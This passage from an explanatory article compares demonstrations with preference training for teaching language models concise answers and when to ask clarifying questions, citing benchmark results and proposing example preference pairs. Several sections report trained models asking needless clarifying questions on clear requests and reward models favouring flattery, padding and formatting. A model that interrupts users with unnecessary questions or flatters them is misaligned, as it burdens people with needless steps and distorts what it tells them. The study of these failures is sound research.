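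This is the clearest success for demonstrations, but the task may have been unusually easy. The researchers created the ambiguity through systematic changes, which a model could learn to recognise without learning what makes a request ambiguous in general. Even after the model learned when to ask, many of its final queries were wrong. With 250 training conversations, only 51.0 per cent of the final queries gave the right result. Using 14,000 raised this to 63.1 per cent but did not improve the choice between asking and answering.

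SFT did badly on Abg-CoQA, a set of questions about short passages in which people had marked the ambiguous questions. It chose correctly between asking and answering 55.3 per cent of the time with 50 conversations, 70.7 per cent with 100 and 56.3 per cent with 250. DPO on the ordinary Gemini pairs chose correctly 88.0 per cent of the time with 250, but scored only 46.8 when asking and answering were weighted equally. A model that never asked would get exactly these two scores if 12 per cent of the requests were ambiguous.

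If that share is right, the SFT model had the opposite fault. With 250 conversations, it chose wrongly on about 44 requests in 100. Only 12 in 100 were ambiguous, so at least 32 of those errors were needless questions. ACT chose correctly 86.2 per cent of the time, but its equally weighted score was 53.3, so it didn't pick out the ambiguous requests very well either. Chen and colleagues warn that a model can learn to ask unnecessary questions from noisy labels, since people don't always agree on which requests are ambiguous.

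Wu and colleagues used the same benchmark to test whether CollabLLM, after online DPO on coding tasks, would know when to ask on other tasks. It asked clarifying questions on 53 per cent of ambiguous requests, up from 16 per cent for the original Llama model, but also on 28 per cent of clear requests, up from 10 per cent. Its average accuracy on the two kinds of request, weighted equally even though few requests were ambiguous, rose from 53.3 to 62.6 per cent.

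Suppose again that 12 per cent of requests are ambiguous. Over 1,000 requests, CollabLLM would ask about 44 more necessary questions than the original model and about 159 more needless ones. The change is worth making only if a necessary question helps at least 3.6 times as much as a needless one annoys. That may well be true for code that takes an hour to run, but perhaps not for a question about a short story. Reinforcement learning and preference training, like SFT, can therefore cause over-asking, even when the reward penalizes length.

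### Coding agents

Coding agents, which edit and run software for users, sometimes ask too few clarifying questions and sometimes too many. *CONTRA* (2026) reports that agents often miss necessary questions when they decide for themselves whether to ask. ClarifyGPT, an earlier method that looks for disagreements among several candidate programs, asks many unnecessary questions.

Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026), in *Asking What Matters*, trained a model to ask better questions before an agent starts work. They removed details such as error messages from reports of real software problems. Qwen3 8B asked the questions, a simulated user answered from the full report, and a separate agent tried to fix the problem. The results cover 250 reports.

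| Who asks | Problems solved | Average questions |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 22.4% | 0 |
| Qwen3 8B after SFT | 24.2% | 1.5 |
| Qwen3 8B after SFT and RL | 36.8% | 3.0 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 |
| Nobody, but the agent sees the full report | 41.6% | 0 |

After SFT on 3,000 examples, the model often asked about details already in the report and reused generic questions. It also asked only half as many questions as it did after RL. But RL used 1,000 different reports, so the comparison doesn't hold the data fixed, and more SFT might also have helped.

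The number of questions can't be the whole explanation, though. The reward also scored whether each question was new, specific, answerable by the user and likely to matter. When the researchers removed the answerability score, the RL model asked 2.5 questions but solved only 24.4 per cent of the problems, hardly more than the SFT model. Reinforcement learning helped because the full reward accurately measured whether questions were useful.

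Rewarding the model for solved problems would have been more direct, but the researchers considered it too expensive because the agent would have had to run for up to 30 steps after every set of questions. Their substitute reward discourages bad questions. In one case, the trained model asked nothing, while GPT-5 asked only questions the user couldn't answer. Vijayvargiya and colleagues think this restraint is a by-product of the reward rather than something the model explicitly learned. Every report in the test was missing information, so the results don't show how often the model would ask questions of someone whose report was complete.

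*When and What to Ask* (2026) compares SFT and RL on data from the same pipeline, which removes one of these difficulties. SFT improved the model's handling of incomplete requests but could hurt its performance elsewhere, notably on HealthBench, a test of answers to medical questions. The RL reward includes a strong penalty for answering too early. Because every training request was missing information, this penalty teaches the model not to guess but gives it little practice at recognising when a request already contains enough information to answer.

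### Putting a price on a question

*When to Ask, When to Answer* gives a general reason why demonstrations might fail to teach a model when to ask. In its game, an assistant has to identify an object in a shop from a list of candidates. It earns 1 point for a right answer, and loses 1 for a wrong answer and 0.1 for each question. For SFT, the researchers wrote a program that asks questions until only one candidate is left, and trained the model to imitate it. About two-thirds of the real training cases needed no question.

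With two candidates left, a guess scores 0 on average, while asking a question that separates them leads to a score of 0.9. If the penalty for a question were 1.1 instead of 0.1, asking would score −0.1 and guessing would be better, but the demonstrations would still show a question. SFT treats a needless question and a wrong answer the same way, as departures from the example, so the model can't learn from it that one is worse than the other. With RL, the developer only has to change the penalty for asking.

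This objection is right about the loss, but a developer can account for the penalty for a wrong choice in other ways, by writing new demonstrations that ask less often or by using the probabilities that SFT produces. Suppose the trained model gives asking a probability of 0.3, and 30 per cent of similar requests really do need a question. If the penalty is 0.9 for missing a necessary question and 0.1 for asking a needless one, the average penalty is $0.3 \times 0.9 = 0.27$ for answering and $0.7 \times 0.1 = 0.07$ for asking. The assistant should therefore ask, though it would do so only 30 per cent of the time if it sampled its reply. A program could read the probability and ask whenever it exceeds 0.1. This needs accurate probabilities, and the erratic results on Abg-CoQA suggest that a few hundred demonstrations don't always provide them.

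The method proposed in *When to Ask, When to Answer* learns when to ask separately from what to write. After SFT on demonstrations, a model with fixed weights writes one question and one answer. A small additional network, trained by RL on the game's score, chooses which to send. Neither step uses preference pairs. According to the paper, this method came closer to the ideal number of questions than GRPO, an RL method that trained the writing and the choice together. But the decision is easier in the game, which lists every object the user could mean and shows the network which ones remain. Someone who asks how to renew a licence supplies no such list, so the model has to work out for itself that they might mean a fishing licence.

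## What the preference pairs have to contain

A preference pair records which of two answers is better, but not why. Training can use any difference between the two answers to lower the loss, so a developer who wants to teach one thing has to control whatever else varies.

The 500 preference pairs in OpenAI's guide, built from variations on ten customer questions, contrast friendly answers with curt ones. The two answers about the late gadget differ in tone, length and use of emojis. A model trained on such pairs could fit the labels by learning to be warm, to use emojis or to write more.

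OpenAI trained on 400 of the pairs, and the average friendliness score on new questions rose by 0.45, from about 2.5 out of 4. The increase doesn't show which difference the model learned, because the scoring instructions treat emojis and exclamation marks as signs of friendliness. In the guide's one printed example, the trained model's reply is friendlier but has no emojis, and it is shorter than the original model's reply (47 words against 63). The trained model also speaks as the shop, saying "we can upgrade your delivery speed", while the original model suggested contacting the store. That change suits a support assistant, but OpenAI didn't set out to teach it.

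Huang and Goyal (2025), in *DCRM*, studied more systematically what models learn from preference pairs. They had GPT-4o-mini name the three most prominent differences between the answers in each of 200 training pairs, then between the answers Llama 2 7B wrote before and after training. The more common a difference was in the pairs, the more common it was between the model's old and new answers. This was true of tone and writing style as well as helpfulness. Only 42 per cent of the differences in the training pairs were ones the researchers wanted the model to learn.

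For another dataset, they always preferred Gemma's answer to Mistral's. Gemma used more emojis, and the trained models picked up habits like this. Llama 3.2 1B's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval fell from 14.2 to 10.3 per cent. When a reward model chose the better answer in each of the same pairs, the win rate rose to 20.0 per cent. Geng and colleagues had more success when they always preferred one model's answers, perhaps because both their models came from the Qwen family and differed less in style.

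### Pairs that differ in little else

One remedy is to make the two answers nearly the same. In *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024), D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues had Llama 3 8B Instruct answer 32,000 prompts. GPT-4 Turbo then revised each answer to make it clearer, more correct and more engaging with as few changes as possible. The revision became the chosen answer and the original the rejected one. One revision corrects a count of Parisian restaurants from two to three and keeps most of the remaining text.

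The researchers built other datasets from the same prompts. In one, GPT-4 Turbo judged which of two Llama answers was better. In another, GPT-4 Turbo wrote a new answer without seeing Llama's, and the new answer always counted as better. The average word overlap between the two answers was highest in the revised pairs, at 43 per cent, compared with 39 per cent in the judged pairs and 24 per cent in the pairs with new answers.

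They trained Llama with DPO and with a loss of their own, APO-zero:

$$-\sigma\big(\beta\,g_\theta(x,y_w)\big) + \sigma\big(\beta\,g_\theta(x,y_l)\big)$$

As before, $g_\theta$ is the change in an answer's log probability relative to the frozen copy. DPO's loss can fall while both answers become less probable, but this loss always penalizes a fall in the chosen answer's probability. The table gives the change in percentage points on two versions of MixEval-Hard, a benchmark of questions with known answers.

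| Preference pairs | DPO: June test | DPO: August test | APO-zero: June test | APO-zero: August test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revision over original | +0.55 | +5.05 | +7.65 | +5.95 |
| Better of two Llama answers | +4.00 | +5.20 | +4.65 | +5.35 |
| New GPT-4 Turbo answer over Llama's | −5.00 | −3.10 | −1.70 | −4.85 |

The revised pairs beat the pairs with new answers by roughly 6 to 11 points, even though GPT-4 Turbo wrote the chosen answers in both. This is good evidence that uncontrolled differences do harm. The evidence for revising answers instead of judging them is weaker, because with DPO the revised pairs did no better than the judged ones. All these figures are somewhat inflated, because they come from the best of 18 checkpoints, selected by their scores on the test itself.

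Training on the revised pairs made the model's AlpacaEval answers longer, by an average of 966 characters with DPO and 520 with APO-zero. The researchers suggest telling the reviser not to add length. Without that instruction, length can be one of the few differences between the two answers in a pair.

Similarity isn't enough by itself, either. Huang and Goyal score a pair by dividing the difference in quality by the total difference:

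$$\text{DCRM} = \frac{\sigma(r_w - r_l) - 0.5}{d_{\text{edit}} + d_{\text{prob}} + 1}$$

Here $r_w$ and $r_l$ are a reward model's scores for the chosen and rejected answers, $d_{\text{edit}}$ is the number of token edits that turn one answer into the other, and $d_{\text{prob}}$ is the gap between their log probabilities under the reference model. Training Llama 2 on the highest-scoring pairs of its own answers raised its win rate from 12.6 to 22.4 per cent. Training on the most similar pairs, regardless of quality, raised it to only 14.8 per cent, because those pairs had lost the useful differences too. Training on the pairs with the largest quality difference, regardless of similarity, also gave 22.4 per cent. In the three other tests where both answers came from one model, considering similarity as well as quality added about 2 points.

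*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) argues that the quality of the chosen answer matters most, and that a large contrast with the rejected answer helps mainly because the chosen answer then tends to be better. It cites experiments in which pairing the best answer with a random one worked about as well as pairing it with the worst. That may be right for general quality, but a developer teaching brevity can't pick the rejected answer at random, because that answer determines whether the pair favours the shorter or the longer one. The rejected answers made the same kind of difference in the bold-header experiment.

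### Lists, bold text and emojis

*From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) compared answers that contained a formatting feature with copies that had only that feature removed. GPT-4 Turbo chose the version with bold text 89.5 per cent of the time, the one with emojis 86.8 per cent and the one with a list 75.8 per cent, counting ties as half. Human voters in Chatbot Arena also favoured bold text and lists, though less strongly, and the study found no human preference for emojis.

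Very little data is enough to give a reward model such a bias. The researchers removed every answer with bold text or lists from a set of UltraFeedback pairs, then added a few pairs whose answers differed only in one of these features. The table shows how often the resulting reward models preferred the version with the feature.

| Pairs added, as a share of the data | Preference for bold text | Preference for lists |
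|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

The added pairs were probably so effective because only the feature could explain their labels. This is a reason to build preference data carefully, and it suggests that a developer might need only a few well-made pairs to teach a difference on purpose.

Deleting the affected pairs works poorly. After the researchers removed every example of bold text, the reward model still slightly preferred it. In a later experiment, deletion removed 57 per cent of the pairs and made the reward model less accurate. The researchers got better results by keeping the data and training a reward model with two scores, one for formatting and one for everything else. Training penalised correlation between the second score and the amount of formatting. The preference for bold text fell from 89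 to 50.5 per cent and the preference for lists from 92.5 to 53, with little or no loss of accuracy.

Another approach is to add counterexamples. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tested five features: length, lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness. They had GPT-4o rewrite answers to contain more of one feature while changing little else, and had three people judge each of 100 pairs per feature. On average, reward models disagreed with the majority 39.4 per cent of the time. To correct the reward models, the researchers had GPT-4o add the feature to the rejected answer in training pairs where neither answer had it. Further training on these pairs lowered the average disagreement to 32.5 per cent.

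Most of the improvement came from reduced disagreement about vagueness (down 22.8 points) and jargon (down 17.1 points). Disagreement about length fell by only 3.4 points. Perhaps the reward model often scored the rejected answer lower even before GPT-4o lengthened it, in which case training on the new pair would have done little to change how the model treats length.

For lists and flattery, disagreement rose by about 4 to 5 points. Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute this to overcorrection, since the original reward models had favored lists about as much as people did and flattery less than people did. The design makes overcorrection likely because the answer with the added feature is the rejected one in every new pair, even if the question calls for a list. Counterexamples also have to include cases where the feature belongs in the better answer.

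### Where the labels come from

A developer also has to decide who or what picks the better answer. Each source of labels has different information about the two behaviours.

| Source of the label | Concise answers | Clarifying questions |
|---|---|---|
| Human rater | Can spot padding, but may not know what the user needs | Can spot an unclear request, but has to guess how the conversation would continue |
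| Model as judge | Can compare many answers cheaply, but may favour long or formatted ones | Also has to guess how the conversation would continue |
| Program | Can count words, but needs a list of required facts to find omissions | Can detect a question, but needs the intended answer to tell whether it helped |
| User's edits | Show what a real user cut or added | Can show that a guess was wrong, but rarely what to ask |
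| Simulated conversation | Can show whether a short answer was enough for a set task | Can show whether a question led to a better answer, but not how much it would annoy a real user |

Preference labels from raters and judges are often debatable. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) reports that in 20 to 30 per cent of the pairs in popular datasets, a reward model scores the rejected answer at least as high as the chosen one. Some of those labels are probably mistakes, but the reward model could also be wrong, and deleting all these pairs would add its biases to the data.

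How raters are asked to judge answers also matters. In *Lecture 8* of his course on post-training, Lambert compares rating scales that allow a tie with scales that force a choice. If a clarifying question and a guess would serve the user equally well, a forced choice between them records noise or the rater's habits. UltraFeedback's labels show weaker formatting biases than those of the other datasets Zhang, Xiong and colleagues examined, possibly because GPT-4 scored truthfulness, helpfulness and two other qualities separately. A developer could likewise ask a judge about missing facts and about padding before asking which answer is better.

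Lambert describes an easy way to make preference pairs for rules that code can check. For example, the developer asks a model to describe the ocean in lower case, asks again without that condition, and marks the answer that meets the condition as preferred. This would work for "always answer in two sentences", but not for "answer as briefly as the question allows".

*Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) points out that one user edit supplies three kinds of training data. The edited text is a demonstration, the edited and original texts form a preference pair, and the amount of editing is a penalty that reinforcement learning can reduce. These can teach the model different things. Suppose a user cuts the 150-word bread answer to 70 words, although 40 would have been enough. SFT on the edit teaches the model to write 70 words, while DPO on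 the pair can push it to write fewer than 70.

Edit size is a crude measure of quality. Deleting 80 needless words is a bigger edit than adding a missing ten-word warning, though the warning may matter more. Edits are also weak evidence of when the model should ask a clarifying question. Someone who wanted to renew a fishing licence might rewrite advice about driving licences, or give up, but wouldn't replace the advice with a question to themselves. A large edit suggests that the model guessed wrong, but the developer still has to supply the question. Misra and colleagues report that combining the three kinds of data worked better than using any one alone, but their tests used simulated users.

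For clarifying questions, simulated conversations are the only source in the table that routinely includes the assistant's next answer, which double-turn labels require. People could provide the same labels by continuing the conversation themselves, but this would cost more.

### Six pairs for brevity

The pairs below illustrate an untested approach based on this evidence. One question is why bread goes stale faster in the fridge, and the other is what to check before signing a lease. In this hypothetical example, people who asked these questions found 40 words enough for the first answer and 300 enough for the second.

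| Question | Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Shortcut this pair blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bread | 40 words | 120 words with the same facts | Longer is better |
| Bread | 40 words | 120 words, including accurate facts about rye | More facts are better |
| Bread | 40 words | "Starch recrystallises" | Shorter is better for simple questions |
| Lease | 300 words | 120 words that leave out repairs and notice periods | Shorter is always better |
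| Lease | 300 words | 400 words with the same facts | Longer is better for complicated questions |
| Lease | 300 words | 260 words that name every topic but don't say what to check | Mentioning every topic is enough |

If every pair has a short preferred answer and a padded rejected one, the model could learn to write as little as possible. If the only addition is the rejected lease answer that omits repairs, the model could instead learn to write very little about simple questions and as much as possible about complicated ones. Each question therefore needs at least one rejected answer that is too short and one that is too long, so that training favors a length between the two.

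The shorter answer wins in three pairs and the longer one in three, but equal numbers aren't enough for DPO, because its loss adds up changes over every token. Suppose training raises the log probability of every word by a tiny amount $\varepsilon$. The initial loss on a pair then changes by about

$$-\frac{\beta\varepsilon}{2}\,\big(|y_w| - |y_l|\big)$$

Making all words slightly more or less probable gains nothing across the dataset only if the length differences add up to zero. In the table they are −80, −80, +38, +180, −100 and +40, which add up to −2. The model can therefore gain almost nothing this way at first, and has to use something else about the questions and answers.

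Both answers in a pair should have the same layout. If the 300-word lease answers had bullet points and the rejected ones didn't, the model could learn to use bullet points. The set also needs many more questions that call for answers of many different lengths. Every 120-word answer in the table loses, so a model could learn to avoid that length even when it suits the question.

The developer also has to decide how to write the padded answers. If the 120-word bread answer begins with the whole 40-word one, the pair shows exactly where to stop, but the two may be similar enough to cause the loss of probability that Razin and colleagues describe. Rewriting the long answer throughout makes them less similar, but they then differ in wording as well as length.

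### Seven pairs for clarifying questions

These pairs are also constructed examples that have not been tested in training. In the table, "the question" means "Which licence, and in which country?" and "the steps" means instructions for renewing a British driving licence.

| Request | Chosen reply | Rejected reply | Shortcut this pair blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| "How do I renew my licence?" | The question | The steps | Always answer |
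| "How do I renew my British driving licence?" | The steps | The question | Always ask |
| "My licence runs out while I'm away next month, so how do I renew it before I go?" | The question | The steps | Answer whenever the request is long |
| "Renew British driving licence?" | The steps | The question | Ask whenever the request is short |
| "How do I renew my licence?", after the user has said that their only licence is a British driving licence | The steps | The question | Ask whenever the latest message is vague |
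| "How do I renew my licence?" | The question | "Could you tell me more?" | Any question will do |
| "What is the capital of Georgia?" | "Tbilisi, or Atlanta if you mean the US state" | "Do you mean the country or the US state?" | Ask whenever a request is ambiguous |

The core of the set is the same request with and without the missing detail. Both versions use the same two replies, but the winner changes. Suppose a model ignores the request and gives the question an advantage of $s$ over the steps. Its average DPO loss on the two pairs is

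$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[-\log\sigma(s) - \log\sigma(-s)\big]$$

This loss is lowest at $s = 0$, where it equals 0.69, the same as before training. Learning to favour questions, short replies or polite replies in general therefore doesn't lower the loss. To lower it, the model has to respond to the words "British driving".

The Georgia pair is included because some ambiguous requests don't justify a clarifying question. When a short answer can cover both meanings, giving it saves the user a turn.

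Before using the labels, the developer should run the conversations. The clarifying question should be preferred for the vague request only if the model can use the user's reply well enough to justify the interruption. The developer should also vary which details are missing and how they are removed. If a program always deletes the words before "licence", the model may learn to spot that deletion and still fail to notice other missing information.

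### Dividing the budget

A developer with a fixed budget has to divide it between demonstrations and preference pairs. Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025), in *Balancing the Budget*, tested different splits in over 1,000 training runs on summarisation, helpfulness, instruction following and school mathematics. Each run started from a base model and used up to 20,000 examples. Some runs used only demonstrations, some used only pairs, and the rest used SFT on demonstrations and then trained on pairs.

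With fewer than 1,000 examples in total, SFT alone did best. With more examples, using a larger share of preference pairs gave better results. On three of the four tasks, training on 5,000 examples, 25% of them demonstrations, worked about as well as training on 20,000 examples, 75% of them demonstrations.

Training on preference pairs alone worked poorly, especially for mathematics. The base model often answered with a word or phrase and no working, even when the prompt asked for steps. DPO on 10,000 pairs produced some working, but not in the requested layout. Using a tenth of the budget for SFT first fixed the layout and greatly improved accuracy. The researchers argue that because DPO discourages large departures from the frozen copy, the copy should already write in roughly the right way. Lowering $\beta$, which weakens that restraint, also helped slightly.

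The same problem could arise with clarifying questions. Suppose a base model asks a question in response to one vague request in 10,000 and guesses the rest of the time. If nine raters in ten prefer the question, the DPO target at $\beta = 1$ is 9 times the original odds, or about nine questions in 10,000 requests. If SFT first raises the rate to one in five, the same pairs would raise it to about 69 per cent.

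The best split also depends on prices. In this study, a synthetic demonstration cost about twice as much as a synthetic preference label (0.23 cents versus 0.11 cents). The researchers estimate that human demonstrations cost between one and two times as much as human preference labels. For concise answers and clarifying questions, pairs might cost more than demonstrations, because shortening an answer or writing "Which licence, and in which country?" takes little time, while a double-turn label requires the rest of the conversation. That would favour spending more on demonstrations than the study's results suggest.

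OpenAI gives a similar reason for recommending SFT before DPO, saying that it leaves DPO with less to change. Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter used different prompts for the two stages because reusing prompts had given worse results in early experiments.

Their models all had fewer than 10 billion parameters, and none of their tasks tested when to ask a clarifying question. The closest task to testing brevity was summarisation, where the judge looked for the important points without irrelevant detail, in no more than two or three sentences. That length is nearly fixed, so SFT may have had an easier task than it would with questions whose answers need anything from 40 to 300 words. Still, if a developer can get only a few hundred examples, the best-supported choice is to use the chosen answers from sets like these as demonstrations and leave out the rejected ones.
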